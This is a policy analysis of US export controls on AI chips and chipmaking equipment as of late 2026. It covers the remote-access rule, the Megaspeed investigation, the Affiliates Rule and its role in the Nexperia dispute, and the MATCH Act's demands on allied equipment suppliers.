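BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

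A country in the capped group could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each buyer could receive up to about 1,700 H100s a year in small orders without a licence, based on the limit of 26.9 million TPP given in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

Companies could also obtain a status that exempted their purchases from the national cap. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a "national" validated end user had its own allocation in the host country, while chips for a "universal" one did not count against any country's cap. Only companies from the United States and its favoured partners could become universal users. An American cloud company with that status could therefore have built a large data centre in Poland without using any of Poland's allocation.

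The favoured group included ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were in the capped group. A company in Munich could have bought 5,000 H100s without a licence, but a company in Warsaw would have needed one for the same order. The Warsaw order would also have used up a tenth of Poland's cap, unless the company had its own allocation.

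The rule also divided the EU's single market. For certain transactions, buyers in the favoured group had to promise not to transfer the chips outside it, and according to a summary on JD Supra, this included renting out access to them. A German cloud company that had made this promise could have served a customer in Paris but not one in Warsaw.

European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected on the day of the announcement. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk, and that all of its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. In the Russia controls, BIS had exempted all 27 members from the first day.

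In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear which parts still applied.

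### American chip sales to China

During those 18 months the administration allowed some AI chip sales to China. In April 2025 it had required a licence for the H20, a slower processor that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter met certain conditions. Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory, is within both limits. The bureau argued that the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

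One condition, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. For every 100,000 H200s that Nvidia sells to American customers, it can apply to send 50,000 to China. The Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import the computing power of about 50,000 H200s over three years. Exporters must also show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American orders, and Chinese buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

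These approvals give allied governments reason to question American requests for tighter controls. Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China the tools to make advanced chips, but it lets an American company sell China some of the finished chips. The revenue share also makes the policy look partly commercial, whereas allied governments mostly have to justify their controls on security grounds.

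South Korea has a particularly good case. Under the December 2024 rules, BIS normally refuses to let Samsung and SK Hynix sell high-bandwidth memory to Chinese chip designers. But SK Hynix can supply the same kind of memory for the H200, which Nvidia will sell in China in competition with those designers' chips.

It is reasonable to treat chips and chipmaking machines differently, because a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a machine can produce new chips for many years. This supports the US position on ASML's scanners, but not the stricter US treatment of South Korean memory, which is a component like Nvidia's processor.

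### The rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries where sending the chips required a licence.

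The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the rule.

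The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. It restores the older licence requirements for China and other countries of concern. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so the new requirements also reach chips made in Taiwan.

#### Licences for five more countries

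Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS justified this by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Stan reports that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption extends to foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

The new exemption from licensing each chip shipment depends on where the buyer or its parent has its headquarters. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, but Malaysian, German and Japanese cloud companies cannot. Under the Russia rules, by contrast, an allied government could earn an exemption by adopting similar controls.

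#### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The other new requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The equivalent number of H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That would fill about 95 servers with eight chips each, a small part of a large AI data centre. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it would take fewer of them to reach the limit.

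The threshold also covers "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. If an operator in Johor rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company, it provides 7.9 million TPP and stays below the limit. If it links that site to another where the same customer rents 500 more, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the licence requirement applies.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips bought for one purpose and later used for another, even if the person who changes the use was not party to the original sale. It has no de minimis threshold, so US-origin chips remain controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own server.

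Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat matters less to operators that already have all the chips they want than to those that plan to expand and will need more American chips.

The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A local branch of TikTok could therefore keep using rented chips to choose videos for its users, but the exemption does not cover training a general AI model.

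Lawyers may also dispute the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier remote access, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". Before November, operators could cite 17 years of BIS opinions in their favour.

### Reactions in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government responded within hours of the announcement on 16 November. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure and talking to US officials about how to secure "trusted access" for Singapore companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They also said Singapore did not condone companies that used their links with the country to get around other countries' export controls.

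Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations into AI servers despite repeated requests. One investigation concerns possible false declarations in purchases of servers, including some from the American manufacturer Super Micro.

Malaysia has more to lose from a slowdown. It has attracted almost $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Some of that growth depends on Chinese demand, and Mustaffa warns in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that projects that rely on this demand may be at risk.

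On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply with the US rules. The government planned to inform all 117 approved projects once the requirements were clear. But Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips, and that he needed shipping documents before he could act against anyone.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that this cooperation had a limit. He said Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he described the US condition as a requirement to export chips made by American companies in Malaysia only to the United States. The November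 rule controls the supply and use of AI chips and contains no such requirement, so Anwar may have been referring to a separate demand in trade talks.

CNA's *Malaysia PM Anwar chooses ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 6 December that Anwar had told Johari and the second finance minister to assess the effect of the US restrictions on Malaysia's semiconductor industry. Anwar called the situation worrying but under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

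### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. US officials suspect that it passed some of the chips on to China. Megaspeed denies this and says it complies with US law.

The US investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The next month, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site together and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month.

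It is unclear how hard the US government pursued the case after that. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc (2026). On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on an open investigation, which is unusual. The Department of Justice (2026) said they wanted to correct inaccurate information.

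On 23 November BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, several related firms in the region and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This is a lower standard than proof that they had diverted chips. BIS will probably refuse applications to supply them.

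Malaysia acted on the listings the next day. Its investment authority decided to advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The trade ministry also pointed out that PT Megaspeed International, which BIS had listed under Malaysia, is an Indonesian subsidiary and not a Malaysian entity.

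The case involves two kinds of conduct that US law has treated differently. Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence was already illegal, but renting out a chip in Malaysia to a Chinese company generally was not, at least on the traditional reading of the rules. Tan cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of Alibaba. If nothing else happened to those chips, they never left the data centre, and the November rule would matter more than the laws against smuggling.

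### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain in which the chips pass through several companies, saying the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

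Huang also acknowledged that Megaspeed had obstructed some of Nvidia's checks. Servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installed them, and Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look in every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

Nvidia denies that it knowingly diverted chips or broke export control law. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. Huang rejected the accusation, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

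His evidence doesn't settle what happened to Megaspeed's chips. Inspectors who could not open every box might miss smuggled servers, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that none went missing. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates, and authorities in Singapore and Malaysia have their own inquiries. Teter had testified the day before, and the Korea Times described the two men's accounts as contradictory.

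### How this differs from transshipment to Russia

AI chips differ from the parts in Russian missiles in ways that make physical diversion easier to police and remote use much harder.

| | Goods for Russia | AI chips for Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Typical item | A cheap, widely sold component | An expensive processor in a large server |
| Value | About $12.5 billion of high-priority goods in 2023, on KSE's early estimate | Billions of dollars of purchases by Megaspeed alone; the diverted share is unknown |
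| Tracing | Through customs codes and parts from captured weapons | Through sales records, inspections and location software |
| Use from another country | Impossible for a part inside a missile | Possible over the internet |
| Intermediate countries | Several have done little to stop the trade | Singapore and Malaysia cooperate in part |

How hard export controls are to enforce depends more on the number of chips than on their total value. At illustrative prices of $30,000 for an AI processor and $5 for a microcontroller, $300 million buys 10,000 processors or 60 million microcontrollers. The processors would fit into 1,250 servers, which inspectors could count, but nobody can follow 60 million microcontrollers through a network of distributors.

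AI servers also need a building with a lot of power and cooling, so they are harder to hide once they are running. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed software, called Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips. But investigators cannot examine smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre the way they can examine chips from missiles recovered in Ukraine.

Remote use of chips has no parallel in the trade with Russia. A missile factory needs the physical component, so customs officers have a chance to stop it at a border. A Chinese AI developer can use chips in Johor without bringing them into China, so the important evidence is the data centre operator's customer records. The operator can check who signed the contract, but a shell company may hide who owns the customer. Garekar notes that Singapore's data centres will have to examine their clients' direct and indirect ownership.

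Singapore and Malaysia have cooperated more with the United States than Kyrgyzstan did with the EU. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for exports of US-origin AI chips, and Singapore let American officials take part in the Megaspeed inspection. Both countries want to keep buying American chips and attracting American investment, which gives Washington more influence over them than the EU has over a transit state that mainly resells goods.

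That influence has limits, because the region's governments also want Chinese business. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes professed neutrality between Washington and Beijing as part of Southeast Asia's appeal to investors. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. These penalties could secure compliance but could also make Chinese investment more attractive.

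### The Chip Security and AI Overwatch bills

Two bipartisan bills in Congress address different parts of the problem. Lawmakers have also tried to add export control measures to the annual defence bill.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a location verification feature before they are exported. The requirement would start within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or that someone had tampered with the feature. The bill covers exports to all foreign countries, including allies.

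Location checks could show that a server sold to Malaysia was running in China, without relying on the buyer to allow an inspection. They would not reveal who was renting a server that had stayed in Malaysia. Chips kept in storage might not report a location.

The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in December 2025, would require BIS to notify Congress before licensing advanced AI chips for China and certain other adversaries, much as the government does for large arms sales. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence through a joint resolution. A president who wanted the sale could veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop the sale.

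## The 50 per cent ownership rule and the Nexperia dispute

The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends partly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. A year earlier, BIS had adopted a broader rule based on ownership, the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more by listed companies. The rule applied for six weeks from 29 September 2025, before the United States suspended it under a truce with China. During those weeks, a conflict over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent was on the Entity List, left European carmakers short of basic chips.

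### How the rule counts ownership

Until then, an Entity List entry covered the named organisation and its branches in the same country, but not its legally separate subsidiaries. In the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS said it made the change mainly because of evasion through new foreign subsidiaries.

BIS adds up the stakes of all listed owners. In its example, two companies on the Entity List own 35 per cent and 15 per cent of a third company, which is not listed. Their stakes total 50 per cent, so the rule covers the third company.

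C is also subject to the stricter of its owners' restrictions. Exporters need a licence to sell A anything under US jurisdiction, with a presumption of denial. For sales to B, they need one only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews those applications case by case. Exporters must therefore treat C like A, even if A held the 15 per cent stake and B the 35 per cent stake.

The rule also applies down chains of ownership. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D, even though A and B together have an indirect interest of only 25 per cent in it.

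Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalise them even for an honest mistake. An exporter that knows a listed company has a stake in a customer but cannot establish its size normally needs a licence. A significant minority stake does not trigger the rule, but BIS treats it as a warning sign. A subsidiary can ask for an exclusion if it poses little risk of passing goods to its owner, and the US agencies that maintain the Entity List must agree unanimously.

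### Ownership tests in sanctions law

BIS took the threshold from the US Treasury's financial sanctions so that companies could rely on checks they were already making. The Treasury also adds up the stakes of different sanctioned owners, and it looks at ownership rather than control.

The EU and the UK apply their ownership tests to asset freezes, and both also cover companies that a sanctioned person controls without owning. Under the Council of the EU's guidance, revised in July 2024, ownership means 50 per cent or more, and separate stakes are added together. The UK's Russia sanctions regulations set the threshold at more than 50 per cent. British authorities do not normally add separate stakes together unless the owners have a joint arrangement or one controls the other's rights.

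| Who owns the company | US Treasury and Affiliates Rule | EU asset freeze | UK asset freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One restricted owner with exactly 50 per cent | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the owner has control |
| Two restricted owners with 35 and 15 per cent | Covered | Covered | Usually not covered, unless they act together or one has control |
| One restricted owner with 40 per cent and the right to appoint most directors | Not covered automatically | Presumed covered | Covered |

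A British exporter that checked its customers only against the UK test could therefore sell American goods to Company C and break the US rule without noticing.

### How Nexperia came under the rule

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips, many of them for cars. It grew out of Philips's semiconductor division. Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia processes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and the UK, then sends them to Asia for cutting, packaging and testing. More than 70 per cent of its chips pass through China at this stage, according to Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026).

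BIS added Wingtech to the Entity List on 2 December 2024 (Baker McKenzie, 2025), the same day it issued the equipment rules that left out South Korea and Taiwan. Nexperia was a separate legal entity, so the listing did not yet apply to it.

Nexperia's managers were already in conflict with Zhang Xuezheng, its chief executive and Wingtech's controlling shareholder. From 2023 Dutch and European managers, with the economics ministry's support, drew up plans for an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang called the plans "unacceptable", according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). He dismissed several Dutch managers and had Nexperia order $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although it needed only about a third of that.

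### The Dutch order and China's export ban

On 30 September 2025, the day after the US rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. Evertiq (2025) reported that the order barred Nexperia for one year from moving operations, dismissing executives or making major strategic decisions without government approval. The order let the ministry block decisions but did not give it ownership, and normal production could continue.

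The next day, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court for corporate disputes, to open an inquiry. The court suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director with a decisive vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

China responded on 4 October by requiring a licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which at first amounted to an export ban. The Dutch order was confidential until it leaked on 12 October, according to *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. China therefore acted before most customers could have known there was a dispute.

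Carmakers could not easily replace the chips, because substitutes must first pass demanding reliability tests. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning of factory closures. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs said in a second letter that delays and uncertainty over Chinese licences had stopped production at some of Nexperia's customers.

On 1 November the United States and China announced that exports would resume. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November, after China had begun to approve shipments. Nexperia still had to tell the ministry if it moved equipment or knowledge between sites. In the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, a member of the Volt party accepted that the minister had needed to step in, but the party compared him to a driver who had floored the accelerator and forgotten to update the navigation.

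### The court cases since then

Suspending the order did not affect the court's measures. By then Nexperia had split, and conflict between its Chinese divisions and those in Europe and Southeast Asia had badly disrupted production. On 11 February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's public summary of the ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, stressed that Wingtech's holding company still owned the shares and had temporarily lost most, but not all, of its votes.

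Each side has also sued the other for damages:

- In January 2026 Wingtech was seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands through arbitration under the Dutch-Chinese investment treaty, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*.
- In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in the Chinese city of Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August the court there froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, including stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries.
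- In November Nexperia began a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies. It accuses them of building a competing supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech rejects the claim.

On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw, within seven days, two of its claims in Dongguan. Wingtech had demanded an end to the Dutch investigation in one claim and, in the other, all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the investigation continued. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could reach €300 million in total. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

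The ruling also let the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia look for investors. Wingtech says the officials have proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company or preparing to sell a majority stake.

### What the US rule caused

The Dutch government says it intervened because of Zhang's conduct. According to the ministry, he was transferring equipment, money and technology to a company he owned outside the Nexperia group, and there were plans to close or sharply reduce Nexperia's European sites. Karremans told parliament that no other country had put pressure on him.

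The court's findings support part of this account. Its judges said the wafer orders showed a conflict of interest and "bordered on recklessness". The court also said that it based its February ruling on the company's interests and that the minister's order played no role.

American pressure had begun well before the order. On 12 June 2025 US officials told their Dutch counterparts it was "problematic" that Nexperia's chief executive was still its Chinese owner, and that he would almost certainly have to go. Tan adds that, according to court documents, Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an exemption if it removed Zhang. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) confirms that the Netherlands was seeking an exemption from the Affiliates Rule.

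The two explanations also overlap. In February 2026 the court found indications that Nexperia's director had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" and stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry. The expected US restrictions may have prompted some of the conduct the Dutch government acted against. The quarrel over Nexperia's management began earlier, so the US rule probably made the crisis more urgent but did not create it.

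China's export ban looks more like a response to the Dutch intervention than to the US rule. The ban applied only to Nexperia, whereas the rule affected subsidiaries of listed companies around the world. But China agreed to ease the ban in the same round of talks that led the United States to suspend the rule, so Beijing may have used Nexperia to gain leverage over Washington as well.

The dispute has continued for more than a year since the suspension, but the rule still affects how it might end. The court-appointed officials argue that returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia's operations at risk, partly because of export controls. The Affiliates Rule counts ownership, so taking away Wingtech's votes would not be enough to exempt Nexperia. Reducing Wingtech to a minority shareholder would exempt it, unless another listed company held enough shares to bring the total to 50 per cent.

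### The suspension and China's parallel measures

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce at the end of October 2025. According to Tan, the United States reduced tariffs and delayed the Affiliates Rule, while China paused its export controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 and set it to return automatically a year later. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

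China announced matching extensions. It extended the suspension of its controls on 16 US organisations by two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after the December 2024 chip rules, and it extended the suspension of that ban until 27 January 2027. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) calls these materials dual-use items, which indicates that exporters still need licences for them.

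The Netherlands was not a party to the truce but was holding its own talks with both countries. More than two weeks after the announcement that Nexperia's exports would resume, the Dutch ministry was still verifying reports of how the process would work.

### Whether allies bear the retaliation

Tan argues that the United States wrote the Affiliates Rule alone and left Dutch industry exposed to China's response. Allies that repeatedly suffer from decisions they did not help make will eventually stop cooperating. China can hurt them through ordinary products such as packaged car chips, so a lead in advanced technology gives them little protection.

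The Nexperia dispute supports this argument only in part, because the Dutch government chose to intervene and says it did so for its own reasons. China also retaliates against the United States itself, which was the target of its ban on gallium and germanium exports. A country can also become a target without following Washington, as the EU did in April 2026, when China retaliated against it for its sanctions on Russia.

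Closer coordination could therefore spread the losses from retaliation among the allies, but it would not prevent retaliation. Tan proposes that the allies agree in advance that if China blocked exports from one of them, all would restrict goods that China cannot easily replace, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. The threat would work only if every government was willing to lose sales over another country's dispute. The 2025 truce makes that harder to believe, since Washington settled its differences with Beijing in bilateral talks.

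The case for acting alone is that consultation takes time and news of a planned rule may leak. BIS put the Affiliates Rule into force on the day it released the text and invited comments afterwards. In 2023, advance notice of the Japanese and Dutch equipment controls had given Chinese companies time to buy heavily before they took effect. The Nexperia dispute also provides some evidence for acting without notice. The Dutch ministry warned the company in early June 2025 that new US restrictions could harm it, and the court later linked the director's change of strategy to that kind of threat.

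But governments can discuss a plan with one another while keeping it secret from companies, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did before their understanding of January 2023. Surprise is also less useful for an ownership rule than for a ban on a machine, because buyers can stockpile machines only before a ban begins, whereas a listed company can reduce its stake in a subsidiary to 49 per cent at any time. By January 2027 the suspension will have given listed companies 14 months to do so, far longer than confidential talks with allied governments would have taken.

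## The MATCH Act and the Dutch objection

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies that supply chipmaking equipment 150 days to match US controls on China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The Affiliates Rule, by contrast, took effect on the day BIS released it. The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June 2026.

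Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a similar bill on 13 April. A House committee approved an amended version by 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50's *HR8170* (2026). On 8 December both chambers released drafts of the annual defence bill that included the act. The two drafts have identical wording on export controls, according to Stan's *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (2026).

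Neither chamber had voted on its draft as of 9 December 2026, though a vote was possible that week. Shortly before the drafts came out, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The act's inclusion in both drafts makes a delay less likely, but Congress could still change or remove it before the final vote.

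### The machines and factories it covers

The version of 2 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets a general test for equipment. A machine or component qualifies if the United States can claim jurisdiction over it and no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes a comparable product in high volume. The first condition excludes almost nothing, because a single chip made with American tools is enough. The bill also names equipment that officials must include:

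- all immersion DUV scanners, however accurate their overlay
- tools that make the vertical connections through stacked chips, such as high-bandwidth memory
- cryogenic etching equipment, which works at very low temperatures
- equipment for depositing cobalt
- any equipment that already needs a licence for a country of concern

The first item would end the separate treatment of ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the Dutch government licenses case by case. The general test could also bring in dry scanners, since Chinese companies have not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) makes it hard for a Chinese machine to count as comparable, because advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would have to consider it at least as good a choice as the market leader's after weighing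 cost, speed and reliability.

The House bill also restricts supplies to any factory in a country of concern that makes advanced chips, and to every factory of certain companies, whatever those factories make. These companies include SMIC, the memory manufacturers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Allies would have to refuse these factories anything that could fall under US jurisdiction, including ordinary tools and spare parts.

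The bill exempts foreign-owned factories in China that already exist when it becomes law, as long as their owners keep running them. Samsung could therefore continue to buy Dutch and Japanese machines for Xi'an, and SK Hynix for Wuxi and Dalian. Both companies would still need the annual US permission for American equipment. The exemption would not cover a new Samsung factory in China, and Xi'an would lose it if Samsung sold the plant to a Chinese company.

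### What happens during and after the 150 days

Under the April bill, the process would run as follows:

1. The Commerce and State departments begin talks with the allies as soon as the bill becomes law. Within 60 days they also give Congress a list of the equipment and factories.
2. By day 90 they brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies.
3. By day 150 they either certify that all supplier countries have adopted the controls or name those that have not.
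4. If any have not, the United States extends its controls to equipment from those countries and bans their exports to the covered factories. It also requires a licence for servicing machines there.

The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. They could lift the US rules for an ally that later adopted the controls. The law would expire five years after it took effect.

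The United States could enforce its controls on a foreign machine by claiming jurisdiction over the machine itself, as it does under the foreign direct product rule, or by forbidding the use of American components in machines for China. The second method would deny ASML those components even if the Netherlands rejected the US claim over Dutch goods.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the allies would have until 30 May 2027, which is a short time to change export control law. In 2023 the first Dutch rule took effect about seven months after the January understanding, even though the Dutch government had already agreed to act.

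### How the text has changed since April

The committee amended and approved a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The draft defence bill restores the shorter deadline but appears to keep some of the committee's concessions.

| | House bill, 2 April | Substitute text, 22 April | Draft defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
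| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Applications to sell covered equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Ban on US technology in several advanced tools that China can still buy |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no fixed policy | Licence |
| Existing foreign-owned factories | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
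| Expiry | After five years | After five years | After five years |

The description of the sales ban in the defence bill comes from McGuire, the former official who urged Congress in 2025 to suspend the allies' exemptions. He told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new text was softer than the original (*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Stan's summary includes a licence for servicing but no policy of refusing such licences.

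The substitute text of 22 April also removed Huawei and Hua Hong from the companies whose factories were covered regardless of what they made, though their advanced factories would still have been covered. It directed officials to consider components such as light sources and the chucks that hold wafers in place, which China's own toolmakers could use to build competing machines.

Another clause in the substitute limits the burden on American companies by stating that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt US controls that allied controls do not match in practice. The Senate's April bill gives more weight to the allies' interests. It describes a diplomatic agreement, supported by "positive incentives", as the most sustainable route, and has officials assess each country separately.

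### One scanner in a Chinese factory

If SMIC bought an NXT:1980i in 2023 for a factory making 28-nanometre chips, it keeps the machine under every version of the bill, but it may lose ASML's help in running it.

Dutch officials now decide case by case whether ASML may supply specially designed parts, software and technology for the scanner. The bill of 2 April would cover the factory because it belongs to SMIC, even though its chips are not advanced. The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so an ASML engineer in the Netherlands could need a licence to advise SMIC by video call.

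If the Netherlands had not matched the US controls by the deadline, BIS would refuse that licence. If it had matched them, Dutch officials would have to refuse it themselves. SMIC would get no help from ASML in either case.

The substitute text would be less strict on maintenance. It would require a licence for servicing without setting a fixed policy of refusal, but shipments of goods to the factory would still face at least a presumption of denial. ASML might therefore get permission to recalibrate the scanner but not to replace a worn part. The draft defence bill could have a similar effect if it treats parts and servicing separately.

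The same scanner in Samsung's Xi'an factory would be exempt, and ASML could service it under the existing rules.

SMIC's machine would still work when the licence requirement began, and its technicians could do routine maintenance and take parts from other scanners. Without the manufacturer's software and calibration, however, breakdowns and defects would probably become more common. It is hard to predict how quickly output would fall.

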